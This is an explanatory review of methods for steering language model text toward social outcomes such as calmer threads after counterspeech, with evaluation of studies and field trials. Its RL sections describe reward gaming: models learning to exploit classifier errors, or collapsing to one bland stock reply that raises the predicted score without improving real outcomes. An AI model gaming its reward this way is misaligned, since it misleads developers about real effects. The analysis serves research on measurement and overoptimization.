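# Steering language model text toward social outcomes: prompts, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and the problem of measuring success

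## What it means to steer text toward an outcome, and the methods used

A language model writes by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. Steering a model means making some texts more likely and others less likely. Developers usually steer toward a way of writing, so that a company's assistant answers politely, briefly or in formal English. They can also steer toward an outcome that occurs after people read the text, such as a quarrel dying down, a customer clicking on an ad, a voter changing her mind or a student passing an exam.

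Writing a civil reply and calming a conversation are different aims, and a reply can achieve one without the other. *Hate Cannot Drive out Hate* (Yu, Blanco and Hong, 2023) reprints a Reddit exchange in which one user says that feminism has "essentially become a hate group full of crazy feminists." A second user replies civilly, "Come on man, most feminists are ok," and asks how anyone can use such a strong term. The next post accuses the second user of lying and adds an obscene name. Suppose somebody had instead written "Rough day? What did they do?", and the first user had complained about one argument with one person and then gone quiet. This invented reply is curt and defends nobody, but it would have calmed the thread.

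Surface attributes, such as politeness, length and tone, are properties that anyone can judge from the text alone. An outcome is something people do, believe or learn after reading the text, such as replying more calmly in a thread. Hong, Blanco and colleagues (2024) draw this distinction in *Outcome-Constrained Large Language Models for Countering Hate Speech*, which deals with counterspeech, or replies that challenge hate speech. They point out that earlier systems aimed for polite, emotional or informative replies but left open how those replies affected the conversation.

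Surface attributes partly predict social outcomes. In the Reddit data of Yu and colleagues, replies with more angry and disgusted words tended to precede more uncivil conversations, though the researchers don't claim the words caused this. But there were exceptions. Of 200 errors they examined from their best prediction model, 18% were rude replies followed by fairly civil conversation, and 16% were civil replies followed by a lot of abuse. These are shares of the model's errors, so they don't measure how often either case occurs on Reddit. One of the civil replies merely objected to an insult and asked the other user to "Mind rule 4, please."

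An outcome depends on who reads the text, what those people said to each other earlier, and how much time passes, none of which is in the text. Researchers can observe an outcome only after someone publishes the text, and they can't observe what a different reply would have done in the same thread at the same moment. Chance also affects the outcome. In the conversations that Yu and colleagues collected, a reply to a hateful comment was followed by only 2.36 comments on average, so a single ill-tempered commenter could decide how a conversation turned out.

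Their results give a rough idea of how well incivility can be predicted from text. They trained a model on Reddit replies, from a collection of 34,115, to predict whether high, medium or low incivility would follow. They scored it by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalizes both missed cases and false alarms. Always guessing the most common level scored 0.32. A model given only the reply scored 0.44, and adding the hateful comment raised this to 0.46. Extra training on related data, such as posts labeled for agreement and attack, raised it to 0.52. The model scored 0.75 on the easier task of telling the most uncivil 5% of cases from the least uncivil 5%. A newer and larger model might do better, but it would still lack facts about the readers that are not in the text.

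A model of this kind, called an outcome classifier, learns from past conversations which category of outcome tends to follow a given text. Its forecast is a proxy, meaning that it stands in for the outcome somebody cares about. Most of the methods below need a proxy because training requires thousands of judgments, and nobody can publish every draft to see what happens.

### Prompts that name the outcome

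Prompting, which changes the request but not the model, takes the fewest resources. Hong and colleagues gave a chat model a hateful comment and asked for a counterspeech reply. Two other versions of the request also named an outcome, one asking for a reply written "so that it could lead to low incivility in the follow-up conversations" and the other for a reply written "so that the hater comes back and has constructive engagement." Comparing these replies with those to the plain request shows the effect of naming the outcome.

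The prompt gives the model a goal but no evidence about how to reach it. Any success must come from the model's earlier training, which included a lot of writing by and about people who argue, apologize and make up. The patterns it learned from that writing may not hold for the intended readers, and nothing in the procedure corrects them. The model may also treat "low incivility" as a request for courteous prose, in which case the prompt controls a surface attribute of the text rather than a social outcome.

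### Supervised fine-tuning on texts that worked

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is further training on example texts that the model learns to imitate. To aim it at an outcome, developers keep only the replies from past conversations that preceded the result they want. For each comment and its reply, training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its predictions, to make each successive token of the reply more probable. Practitioners normally leave the prompt's tokens out of this calculation (Lambert, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*), so the model practices writing the replies and not the abusive comments that provoked them.

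Developers often fine-tune language models with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a technique from Hu, Shen and colleagues' *LoRA* (2021). It freezes the original weights and trains only pairs of small matrices, whose products are added to those weights. For GPT-3, this cut the number of trainable weights by a factor of up to 10,000. *LoRA Without Regret*, from the AI company Thinking Machines, found in experiments that LoRA matched the performance of full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized datasets.

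SFT is limited as a way to steer text toward an outcome because its training data contain only successes. Suppose, as an invented example, that people wrote 1,000 replies to hostile comments. In 900 they scolded the commenter, and the thread calmed down 30% of the time. In the other 100 they asked a question, and it calmed down 60% of the time. Assume that the replies caused the difference. The training data then contain 270 scoldings and 60 questions. A model that imitates these data perfectly scolds in 82% of its replies, and about 35% of its threads calm down. That is barely better than the 33% achieved by the people it learned from, even though asking a question worked twice as often as scolding.

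When a file keeps only the successful texts, each kind of text's share of the file equals its original frequency times its success rate, rescaled so that the shares add up to one. A common habit with middling results can therefore take up more of the file than a rare one with good results. Because the failures are missing, the file doesn't show how often the common habit fails.

### Reward models and best-of-n selection

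Training a reward model also uses the texts that failed. A reward model is usually a language model with an extra layer that outputs a single score for a prompt and a text. In the standard use, described by Lambert, human raters pick the better of two answers to the same prompt, and the reward model learns to match their choices. When the aim is an outcome, readers' behavior can replace the raters' choices. In *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025) used records of ads that ran with several texts but the same image and target audience, and labeled the text with the higher click-through rate (the share of views that led to a click) as the preferred one.

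They also tried to predict each text's click-through rate directly, but the resulting model was worse at ranking similar texts, which is what choosing between drafts requires. A dull sentence under a good photograph may earn more clicks than a better sentence under a poor one. Comparing pairs of texts under the same photograph removes the photograph's effect.

The usual way to turn pairs into scores is the Bradley-Terry model. If texts A and B have scores r(A) and r(B), the model sets the probability that A wins the comparison at

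P(A beats B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

The probability that A wins depends only on the gap between the scores. A gap of 0 means even odds, a gap of 1 means that A wins about 73% of the time, and a gap of 2 about 88%. Training lowers −log P(winner beats loser), averaged over all pairs in the data. This raises each winner's score relative to the loser's, with the strongest push on pairs that the model currently ranks the wrong way round. When a question is paired with a scolding in the invented data above and exactly one of them calmed its thread, the question wins 78% of the time, which corresponds to a score gap of about 1.25. The standard formula gives a pair decided by chance the same weight as a pair with a clear winner.

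The simplest way to use a reward model or outcome classifier is best-of-n selection. The language model writes n drafts, the scorer rates them all, and the developer publishes the one with the highest score. The language model does not change. Suppose its drafts follow the human mix of nine scoldings to one question, and the scorer correctly prefers questions. Ten drafts have a 65% chance of including at least one question, so about 50% of the threads would calm down, compared with 33% for a single draft.

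Best-of-n requires the model to write n drafts for every reply, and it can only choose among those drafts. In rejection sampling, a related procedure, developers fine-tune the model on the chosen drafts so that it later needs fewer attempts.

### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning (RL) changes the model's weights so that it produces high-scoring text more often. Hong et al. and Jiang et al. both used proximal policy optimization (PPO), which repeats the following cycle.

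1. The current model writes replies to a batch of comments.
2. The reward model or classifier scores each reply.
3. The algorithm subtracts the score that it expected, which a second network has learned to estimate. The remainder, the advantage, is positive for replies that did better than expected and negative for the others.
4. An update makes the tokens of replies with a positive advantage more probable and those of replies with a negative advantage less probable.

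"Proximal" refers to a limit on the fourth step. PPO tracks the ratio between a token's probability under the updated model and its probability under the model that wrote the reply. With a limit of 20%, PPO stops pushing up the probability of a token from a successful reply once it has risen by 20%, and stops pushing down the probability of a token from a poor reply once it has fallen by 20%. The model then writes a new batch of replies. A later variant, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), drops the second network and compares each reply's score with the average score of several replies to the same prompt.

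Many small steps can still carry a model a long way, so developers add a penalty for the total distance traveled. The quantity that training tries to make as large as possible becomes

average reward − β × KL(trained model, starting model)

The reward is the score from the reward model. KL stands for Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The algorithm estimates it by sampling texts from the trained model, subtracting each text's log probability under the starting model from its log probability under the trained model, and averaging the differences. The average is zero if the two models are identical, and around 2 if the trained model's texts are typically about seven times as probable as they were under the starting model. The algorithm multiplies the KL by β and subtracts the result from the reward, so at β = 0.1, a KL of 2 lowers the reward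 by 0.2 points.

Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025) note in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* that, without such a restraint, a model may start producing broken text or repeating the same few answers. It may also overoptimize, meaning that the score keeps rising while the real outcome does not improve. Lambert reports that most implementations of RL from human feedback still used a KL penalty in 2026.

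For this objective, mathematicians can write down the ideal result. The best possible model gives each text a probability proportional to

(probability under the starting model) × exp(reward / β)

In the running example, the starting model writes questions 10% of the time, and questions score 1.25 points more than scoldings. At β = 1, the ideal model writes questions 28% of the time, and 38% of threads calm down. At β = 0.25, it writes questions 94% of the time, and 58% of threads calm down, close to the 60% that would calm down if it wrote only questions. SFT on successes has no setting like β, because it only multiplies the starting model's frequencies by the success rates.

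The same exponential also magnifies the reward model's mistakes. If the model reversed the scores, training at β = 0.25 would nearly eliminate questions and reduce the share of calm threads to 30%, below the human writers' starting level, but the reported reward would look just as good as before.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model on pairs of preferred and rejected texts, without a separate reward model or repeated rounds of generating and scoring text. It makes the preferred text more probable relative to the rejected one, compared with the starting model, and a setting β again controls how far the model moves from the starting model.

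In RL, the evidence about readers usually comes from clicks or conversations collected before training begins. A reward model turns this evidence into scores for the texts the language model writes. The scores reflect both successes and failures, which is the advantage over SFT, but training gathers no new evidence about readers. It also does not search every possible text. As Zhao and colleagues point out, a low-scoring text loses probability directly only if the model writes it. Similarly, a reply that would calm almost any thread earns no reward if the model never tries it.

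The model also learns little from each RL trial. Thinking Machines estimates that SFT can draw information from every token of an example, whereas this kind of RL learns roughly one bit per text, the equivalent of a yes or no. But most of what SFT learns from a successful reply concerns its wording, including wording that had nothing to do with the success. The single score in RL carries less information, but it reflects the result or a forecast of it.

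### Three questions for every case

Developers often reward something narrower than their stated goal. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that advertisers ultimately want purchases, but they rewarded text for predicted clicks because purchases were too rare to give a clear signal.

A forecast of the outcome may come from a classifier, a reward model, a simulated reader or the language model's own response to a prompt. The people and texts a forecast is based on matter, because a reward model trained on last year's human writing may have to score machine writing unlike anything in its training data.

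To check convincingly whether the outcome happened in the hostile thread example, researchers would take many similar threads, post the new kind of reply in a random half and another reply or none in the rest, and count the abuse that followed. Scoring the new replies with the classifier that supplied the reward is much easier, but it shows only that the model has learned to write replies the classifier scores highly, not how people in the thread would respond to them.

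## Replies to hate speech trained on predicted conversation outcomes

In an early experiment, which appeared in November 2024, Hong and colleagues tried prompting, best-of-n selection, SFT and RL on the same hateful comments, aiming for the same outcomes. They used Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023, mostly in its smallest chat version because they lacked the computing power to train the next size up. They posted none of the replies because they thought doing so would be difficult and "arguably unethical," so all their results are forecasts by a classifier or opinions of human raters. Other teams have since tested machine-written counterspeech on live platforms.

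### Scoring a conversation

One of the two outcomes was low incivility in the conversation after a reply. Hong and colleagues measured it with a score that Yu and colleagues had devised:

S = αU − (1 − α)C

U is the sum of the square roots of the number of uncivil comments each user wrote after the reply. C is the same sum for civil comments. The weight α sets how much incivility matters. At α = 0.8, the value both teams used, an uncivil comment counts four times as much as a civil one.

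Suppose one user posts 4 uncivil comments, another posts 1, and a third posts 9 civil ones. Then U = √4 + √1 = 3, C = √9 = 3, and S = 0.8 × 3 − 0.2 × 3 = 1.8. The square roots limit the influence of people who post a lot. If nine different users had each written one of the civil comments, C would be 9 and the score would fall to 0.6.

Yu and colleagues chose 0.8 by judgment and suggested that each platform adjust it to the incivility it tolerates. To check the score, they had two annotators read pairs of conversations and pick the more uncivil one. The score matched the annotators' choice in 94% of the 194 pairs on which they agreed, compared with 89% for the plain percentage of uncivil comments. The check left out 46 pairs on which the annotators disagreed, which were presumably the hardest.

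The researchers then ranked the conversations by score and called the top quarter high incivility, the middle half medium and the bottom quarter low. In the data of Yu and colleagues, low meant a score of −0.20 or less, so a single civil comment after the reply was enough. A reply that nobody answered scored 0 and counted as medium. Unanswered replies are common. *Measuring and Forecasting Conversation Incivility* (Yu, Arnold and colleagues, 2024) sorted 38,041 replies with a revised score, and 92% of the medium group had no comments after them. "Low incivility" therefore describes a reply that starts a civil discussion. A reply that immediately ends a quarrel counts only as medium, although many moderators would be glad of it.

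The other outcome was whether the person who wrote the hateful comment stayed away after a reply, came back with more hate, or came back without it. Hong and colleagues considered the last of these, non-hateful reentry, the best result because it suggests that the reply changed the person's behavior. This is a modest standard, since somebody who repeats the same opinion in milder words meets it. The researchers also looked only at direct answers to the reply, so they would miss abuse that the same person posted further down the thread.

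Calming a thread can conflict with bringing the person who posted hate speech back to it. In their follow-up study, Yu and colleagues looked at 4,537 users who had received both hostile and friendly posts. These users rejoined the conversation more often after the hostile ones. Friendly replies may therefore be better for ending a dispute but worse for drawing people back.

### The classifiers behind the reward

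Hong and colleagues took their training data from 39 subreddits, Reddit's topic forums, which they chose because they were likely to contain abuse. Software classifiers identified hateful comments and the replies that challenged them, then labeled whether the comments that followed were uncivil or hateful. Any classification errors carried over into the outcome labels.

Hong and colleagues used these labels to train two outcome classifiers, one for incivility and one for reentry. Both were versions of RoBERTa, a 2019 language model that developers use to sort texts into categories rather than to write them. Each classifier took the hateful comment and the reply as input.

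The incivility classifier had a weighted F1 of 0.46, compared with 0.32 for always guessing medium. For low incivility, the category that mattered most, its F1 was only 0.29. It found 27% of the conversations that had low incivility, and 32% of its forecasts of low incivility were correct. Random guessing would be correct roughly 25% of the time, because the category is defined to contain about a quarter of all conversations. The reentry classifier also had a weighted F1 of 0.46. It was better at forecasting a non-hateful return (F1 of 0.61) than a hateful one (0.25).

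Hong and colleagues acknowledge that these scores are low, but argue that the classifiers can still compare methods because they reliably identify which of two replies will lead to a better outcome. As evidence, they cite F1 scores of 0.66 to 0.75 from Yu and colleagues. But those scores come from the easier task of sorting single replies into the most and least uncivil, where random guessing would score about 0.5. The score was 0.75 when the task used only the 5% of replies at each end, and fell to 0.66 when it used 20%.

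The test did not measure whether the model could pick the better of two replies to the same hateful comment, which a comparison of methods requires. The replies it classified answered different comments, so the model could do well partly by recognizing which comments tend to start fights. The test also left out the large middle group, where many machine-written replies may belong.

For reinforcement learning, Hong and colleagues converted the forecasts into rewards. A forecast of low incivility earned 2 points, medium 1 and high 0. In the reentry version, a forecast of a non-hateful return earned 2 points, no return 1 and a hateful return 0. They then subtracted the usual KL penalty, with β starting at 0.1. The points did not depend on the classifier's confidence, so a reply narrowly classified as "low" earned as many as one clearly classified that way.

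The hateful comments for RL and testing came from another collection, for which paid crowdworkers had written replies to hateful Reddit comments. Hong and colleagues set aside 2,843 comment-reply pairs for testing. For SFT, they used real Reddit replies that had preceded one of the desired outcomes, along with examples from existing counterspeech collections that were not selected by outcome. One of these collections was CONAN, for which experts at non-governmental organizations wrote replies to anti-Muslim hate and language models expanded the set.

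### Forecasts and human ratings

On the 2,843 test comments, the main methods compared as follows. Human raters judged 50 replies from each of three models.

| Source of the replies | Forecast: low incivility | Forecast: non-hateful reentry | Human raters: effective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 23% | 18% | not rated |
| Prompt asking for low incivility | 54% | 49% | not rated |
| Same prompt, best of 10 | 86% | 55% | 54% |
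| SFT on threads with low incivility | 18% | 35% | not rated |
| SFT on CONAN | 23% | 48% | 80% |
| RL rewarded for low incivility | 77% | 71% | 72% |
| Crowdworkers | 27% | 37% | not rated |

The figures for the crowdworkers are forecasts too, because they wrote their replies for a dataset and not for the threads.

Naming the outcome in the prompt more than doubled the share of replies predicted to be followed by low incivility. Part of the gain came from Llama 2 answering more often. Empty replies, which counted as failures, fell from 17% of comments with the plain prompt to 8% with the civility prompt.

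Choosing among several replies also had a large effect. With the plain prompt, which didn't mention civility, the share of replies with a good forecast rose from 23% to 69% when the classifier picked the most promising of ten. With the civility prompt, picking from five replies brought the share to 81%, and picking from ten added only 5 points more. RL reached 77% with a single reply per comment.

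SFT on successful threads scored 18%, below the plain prompt's 23%, but the classifier's weakness may explain much of this apparent failure. The classifier correctly labeled only 27% of the real conversations with low incivility, so a model that perfectly reproduced the replies in those conversations might also have scored only about 27%. This makes the forecast a poor test of SFT.

The human ratings gave the opposite ranking. Two graduate assistants judged the replies without knowing where each came from. They answered yes or no to whether each reply suited the conversation, was relevant, and was effective, meaning likely to stop the spread of hate and encourage constructive conversation. The best-of-10 replies, which had the best forecasts, received the lowest rating for effectiveness, while the SFT replies received the highest despite having the worst forecasts of the three.

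The SFT model in this comparison was trained on CONAN, because Hong and colleagues chose the version of each method with the most forecasts of low incivility. The raters never saw replies from the model trained on successful Reddit threads, so their 80% is some evidence for imitating experts but no evidence about imitating replies that worked.

The classifier's forecasts and the raters' judgments differed most for this model. The classifier predicted high incivility after about half of the model's replies (1,429 of 2,843), but the raters judged 40 of the 50 they rated to be effective. Only posting the replies could show which was more accurate.

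The ratings are also weak evidence. The gap between 80% for SFT and 72% for RL is four replies out of 50 and could easily be chance, although the gap between 80% and 54% is probably real. The two raters' first answers about effectiveness matched for only 64% of the replies, and they settled the rest by discussion. Two people who each said yes at random to 69% of replies, the average share in the final ratings, would agree 57% of the time.

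The raters noticed a fault that the classifier missed. They found 88% of the best-of-10 replies relevant but only 50% suitable for the conversation. Llama 2 often produced an essay, a letter or a script with several speakers. One answer to a comment attacking transgender people had a title and an introduction addressed to "fellow Redditors." The classifier was trained on ordinary Reddit replies, which gave it little basis for judging an essay. Current models follow instructions about format much better than Llama 2 did, so repeating the experiment with one would probably reduce this fault, but it would not improve the classifier.

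### What the RL models learned to write

The classifier used to score the replies was also used to provide the reward for RL and to select the best of ten replies. The SFT models did not use it in either way, so the scores were biased in favor of RL and selection. The forecasts also exaggerate the gains. If the classifier were as accurate on machine-written replies as on human ones, a rise in "low" forecasts from 23% to 86% would mean that the share of real conversations with low incivility rose by only about 6 percentage points, and selecting replies for favorable forecasts tends to reduce that accuracy. A second classifier, trained on separate conversations, would have allowed a fairer comparison, though it might have made many of the same errors.

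Some of those errors are easy to exploit. The follow-up study by Yu and colleagues examined errors from their best model and found that 26% involved rhetorical questions and 18% irony or sarcasm. The model forecast low incivility after "Maybe go look in a mirror?", but the conversation that followed was highly uncivil. RL could train a language model to write more replies like this, because it rewards a reply for a forecast of low incivility even when the forecast is wrong.

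Hong and colleagues' published examples suggest that their RL model instead learned to be courteous and general. One reply that raters liked begins "It is important to treat everyone with respect and dignity" and would fit almost any insult. Another, which they disliked, apologizes and declines to join a discussion that contains a slur. The good SFT example is much sharper and tells the other user "you are living in a fantasy world."

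The reentry forecasts also suggest a general style. The classifier predicted non-hateful reentry for 71% of replies from the RL model rewarded for low incivility, but only 62% of replies from the model rewarded for reentry itself. Both classifiers probably give good forecasts to the same calm tone, a surface attribute. If they had learned separate ways of reaching separate outcomes, each model should have done best on its own goal.

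In a further test, Hong and colleagues started from a Llama 2 model that they had first fine-tuned on the crowdworkers' replies. RL for low incivility then removed nearly all variety from the model's replies. Their type-token ratio, the number of different words divided by the total number of words, was 0.00 to two decimal places, compared with 0.09 for the crowdworkers' replies. The model also used only words that appeared in the crowdworkers' replies. It apparently gave nearly the same reply to every comment.

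The automatic measures of writing quality did not detect this repetition. They score each reply separately for grammar, redundancy and focus, so a correct sentence gets the same good score every time the model repeats it. The two RL models that started from the crowdworkers' style had some of the highest quality scores in the experiment.

The reward favored such a collapse because a bland reply that reliably scored 1 point beat the fine-tuned model's average before RL. Based on the forecasts for the test comments, that average rose from 0.49 points per reply to 1.28 after RL. About two thirds of the later replies had a forecast of medium incivility, which scores 1 point, and hardly any had a forecast of high incivility.

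The KL penalty should discourage a model from repeating itself, but at β = 0.1 it may be too small. Suppose, for illustration, that the starting model would write a stock reply once in 1,000 attempts. A model that writes only that reply has a KL of ln 1,000, or about 6.9, so its penalty is 0.69 points. This is smaller than the gain of 0.79 points, so repeating the reply still raises the total reward. The risk is greater for a model already fine-tuned on a narrow set of replies, because its stock replies are common to begin with and the penalty for repeating them is low.

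Readers of a real forum would notice a reply repeated a hundred times and might start to ignore or mock it. The classifier's score can't reflect this, because its input is one comment and one reply.

### Whether the reply caused the calm

The classifiers and the SFT models learned from threads in which a reply preceded a good outcome, but the reply may not have caused it. Some hateful comments provoke nobody, and some forums have patient members, so almost any reply in those threads looks successful. For example, if the members of a forum take no insult seriously and answer each one with "lol," a model fine-tuned on its calm threads would learn to write "lol" even where it makes people angrier.

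The hateful comment alone predicts the outcome almost as well as the reply does. Yu and colleagues reached an F1 of 0.42 for predicting incivility from the hateful comment alone and 0.44 from the reply alone. *Echoes of Discord* (Song, Perez and colleagues, 2025) found the same pattern in forecasting how haters react to counterspeech. Its best type of model scored 0.73 with the hateful comment, 0.74 with the counterspeech and 0.77 with both. These scores don't measure how much each text contributes to the outcome, because people adapt their replies to the comment they are answering.

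Song and colleagues found that outcomes also varied by type of forum. Haters returned with more hate after 27% of the counterspeech in meme forums but only 15% in discussion forums. Selecting successful replies as training data would therefore favor the style of discussion forums, whether or not that style helps.

RL doesn't avoid this problem, even though the model tries different replies to the same hateful comment, because the classifier that scores those replies was trained on the old threads. If people tend to answer mild comments politely and vicious ones angrily, polite replies will precede calmer conversations even if politeness has no effect. Giving the classifier the hateful comment as well removes part of this bias, but not the part caused by differences in moderators, readers or earlier quarrels that can't be seen in the comment and reply.

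Hong and colleagues conclude that their methods effectively steer counterspeech toward the desired outcomes, but they warn that the classifiers may bias the evaluation and that readers should treat its conclusions with caution. Their results support the narrower claim that prompting, selection and RL steer replies toward better predicted outcomes.

### Later work on forecasting

*Echoes of Discord* provided more detailed data on haters' reactions. Song and colleagues collected 5,723 pairs of a hateful comment and a counterspeech reply from 42 subreddits. The hater came back to the conversation without hate in 47% of cases, came back with hate in 20% and stayed away in 33%. The researchers left out replies that nobody answered, so the share of haters who stay away must be higher on Reddit as a whole.

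Haters more often returned to the conversation after counterspeech with more second-person pronouns and negative words, and more often stayed silent after counterspeech with more positive words. Those who returned were more likely to do so without hate if the reply had used more respectful language, and more likely to post hate again if it had used aggressive language and exclamations. These are correlations, so the same doubts about cause apply.

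Their best classifier was a version of BERT, RoBERTa's predecessor, with extra training on toxicity, counterspeech and personal attacks. It reached a weighted F1 of 0.77 on the three reactions, compared with 0.46 for Hong and colleagues' reentry classifier on different data. Llama 3.1, a much larger model with eight billion weights, scored 0.46 after fine-tuning. Without fine-tuning it scored 0.33, barely above the 0.31 for always guessing the most common reaction.

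The true gap between BERT and the fine-tuned Llama model may be smaller than the reported one. The best BERT model's averages are possible only if all three reactions were equally common in its test data, while the fine-tuned Llama model's averages fit the natural mix of 20%, 47% and 33%. The two models therefore seem to have been tested on different data. A classifier used on Reddit would have to handle the natural mix.

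Forecasts of incivility in the whole conversation improved less. In their follow-up study, Yu and colleagues revised the incivility score to separate friendly comments from neutral ones, but this made little difference to its agreement with human judgment. The best version of the score reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.68, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, and a version that ignored friendly comments reached 0.67. Two human annotators reached 0.84 with each other.

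Their best model for forecasting the level of incivility had an F1 of 0.51, compared with 0.35 for always guessing "medium". GPT-4o, a general-purpose model that OpenAI released in 2024, scored at most 0.42 when prompted for forecasts. They also found that replies with more words, pronouns, questions and negations were more likely to draw comments and more likely to draw uncivil ones. A system rewarded mainly for avoiding incivility could therefore learn to write short replies that people have no reason to answer.

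Another approach is to simulate the rest of the conversation. In *Forecasting Conversation Derailments Through Generation* (2025), a language model writes several possible continuations of a thread, a classifier judges each one together with the original comments, and a majority vote decides the forecast. The researchers first had to fine-tune the model on real conversations, because safety training made ordinary models unlikely to write the offensive comments a realistic continuation may include. Such a forecast can account for how an argument might develop, but its accuracy depends on how well the simulated users match the real ones.

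### Later work on training counterspeech

Several later RL systems for counterspeech have gone back to rewarding properties of the text. CoARL (Hengle and colleagues, 2024) used automatic scores as the reward to make replies less toxic and better argued. *Contextualized Counterspeech Can Be More Persuasive Than Generic Counterspeech* (2026) describes another RL system, by Wang and colleagues, that rewarded factual accuracy and faithfulness to evidence. It also notes that most systems still write from the toxic message itself and pay little attention to the surrounding conversation or the person who wrote the message. Much of a reply's outcome depends on that conversation and that person.

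*Speaking at the Right Level* (2025) used GRPO to tailor replies to health misinformation for readers with low, medium or high health literacy. A reader who can't understand a correction is unlikely to benefit from it. In one comparison for readers with low health literacy, the trained system raised the politeness score from 0.72 to 0.84 and predicted user preference from 0.71 to 0.74, while factual accuracy stayed at 0.89. Reading level, politeness and accuracy are easier to score than how a thread develops. None of these scores measures whether readers stopped believing the false claim.

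Other recent systems use several cooperating models. *Counter with Evidence!* (2026) identifies the type of abuse, retrieves examples and evidence, and aims for a reply that resembles constructive, non-toxic human writing. *A Multi-Stage Agentic Framework for Effective Counter-Narrative Generation and Refinement* (2026) comes closer to targeting an outcome, because it uses feedback from a simulated audience to revise answers to pro-Russian narratives about the war in Ukraine. Human evaluators confirmed the differences between the revised and unrevised answers, but the evidence that the answers weaken the narratives comes from a simulated experiment.

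Research on real counterspeech suggests that the choice of outcome can change which replies look good. Hickey and Fessler (2026), in *Assessing How Hate, Counterspeech, and Toxicity Affect Hate Group Newcomers*, studied people who had recently joined hate subreddits. Newcomers who used hate speech and received counterspeech were less likely to continue posting there. Toxic counterspeech was as effective as non-toxic counterspeech at getting newcomers to leave, but it made continued hostility within the same discussion more likely. A reward for calm in the thread would therefore penalize toxic replies despite their equal effect on whether newcomers left. Hong and colleagues' reentry reward would give a reply only 1 point out of 2 if the hater left the conversation, even if that person never returned to the forum.

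## Machine-written replies to hate speech tested on live platforms

Hong and colleagues chose not to post their replies, so they relied on forecasts. At least two other teams have posted machine-written replies under real hateful posts. One team tracked what the people who wrote those posts did next, and the other counted the likes the posts received from other users.

### Tailored and generic replies on X

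Bär, Maarouf and Feuerriegel (2024), in *Generative AI may backfire for counterspeech*, ran a field experiment on X (formerly Twitter) with 2,664 users who had posted hateful content in June and July 2024. They found the posts by keyword, read them to confirm that they were hateful, and randomly assigned each user to one of five groups. One group got no reply. The other four got a public reply that either appealed to empathy for the people under attack or warned the user about the consequences of such posts. For each strategy, users in one group got one of five generic messages that people had written in advance, and users in the other got a reply that Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 wrote for their specific post.

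The researchers registered their analysis plan in advance and followed each user for two weeks. They recorded whether the user deleted the original post, how many hateful posts the user wrote afterward, and how much the average toxicity of the user's posts changed. A classifier counted the hateful posts, and Google's Perspective tool scored toxicity.

| Reply | Deleted the post | Later hateful posts per user | Change in toxicity |
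|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.1% | 9.07 | +3.4% |
| Generic empathy | 3.9% | 9.20 | +3.0% |
| Tailored empathy | 3.7% | 8.18 | +9.7% |
| Generic warning | 7.7% | 8.04 | +1.9% |
| Tailored warning | 5.2% | 9.16 | +4.5% |

These are plain averages, so Bär and colleagues then adjusted for differences between users, such as how much hate they had posted before. After adjustment, users who got a generic warning wrote 1.03 fewer hateful posts than users who got no reply. The p-value was 0.022, meaning that a gap at least this large would appear about 2% of the time if the warnings had no effect. The estimate and p-value imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.1 to 1.9 fewer posts. No other type of reply did significantly better than sending none on any of the three measures.

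The case that tailored replies backfired depends on three further results, with intervals again worked out from the p-values:

- Users who got tailored empathy were 2.9 percentage points less likely to delete their post than users who got no reply (interval 0.2 to 5.6).
- Users who got a tailored warning wrote 0.84 more hateful posts than users who got a generic warning (0.1 to 1.6).
- Toxicity rose by 2.8 points more after tailored empathy than after generic empathy (0.0 to 5.6).

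The drop in deletions is poor evidence against language models, because generic empathy lowered deletions by almost as much (2.6 points, p = 0.055). The numbers are also small. If the groups were equal in size, about 20 users deleted their posts after tailored empathy, compared with 38 after no reply. Tailored warnings did worse than generic ones, but not worse than no reply. The gap in toxicity between the two kinds of empathy was 6.8 points before adjustment and 2.8 after. Random assignment should make the groups similar, so a change that large suggests the measure is very noisy.

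The researchers made 18 comparisons in their main analysis, and four had a p-value below 0.05. Chance alone would produce about one. But the four are not independent, since each involves either the generic-warning group or the tailored-empathy group, and none would remain significant after a standard correction for multiple tests. In a separate analysis of paying X subscribers, those who got tailored empathy wrote more hateful posts than non-subscribers who got it (p = 0.012), but the gap between tailored and generic warnings was no longer significant (p = 0.107). The data are much better evidence that tailoring brought no visible benefit than that it did harm.

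Bär and colleagues suggest that users recognized the tailored replies as machine-written and felt deceived or resisted them. They have no direct evidence for this because they didn't ask the users, and the replies came from accounts with ordinary English names that also posted about sunsets. The results don't fit this explanation neatly either, since users who got tailored empathy wrote fewer hateful posts than those who got generic empathy, although the difference was not significant.

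The design also can't separate the effects of tailoring and authorship, because people wrote all the generic messages and a model wrote all the tailored ones. Adding generic messages written by a model and tailored ones written by people would have separated the two. *Contextualized Counterspeech Can Be More Persuasive Than Generic Counterspeech* found that tailored replies could outperform generic ones, but it measured perceived quality rather than the behavior of people who had posted hate.

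### Trials of human-written replies

Bär and colleagues modeled their generic messages on an earlier experiment that had nearly the opposite result. In *Empathy-based counterspeech can reduce racist hate speech* (2021), Hangartner, Gennaro and colleagues studied 1,350 Twitter users who had posted xenophobic or racist tweets. The researchers replied to each user with an appeal to empathy, a warning that friends and family could see the tweet, or a humorous picture of an animal, except for a control group that got no reply. Over four weeks, users in the empathy group were 8.4 percentage points more likely than the control group to delete the tweet (interval about 2 to 15) and sent 1.3 fewer xenophobic tweets. Warnings and humor had no significant effect.

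The Immigration Policy Lab's *Empathy Helps Counter Hate Speech* puts the fall in xenophobic tweets at about one third. This estimate is uncertain. The p-value was 0.056, or 0.112 after correction for multiple tests, and the researchers had not planned to analyze this count separately. Their planned measure, xenophobic tweets as a share of all tweets, did not change significantly. Users in the empathy group also sent about 92 fewer tweets overall, so the replies may have made them tweet less in general.

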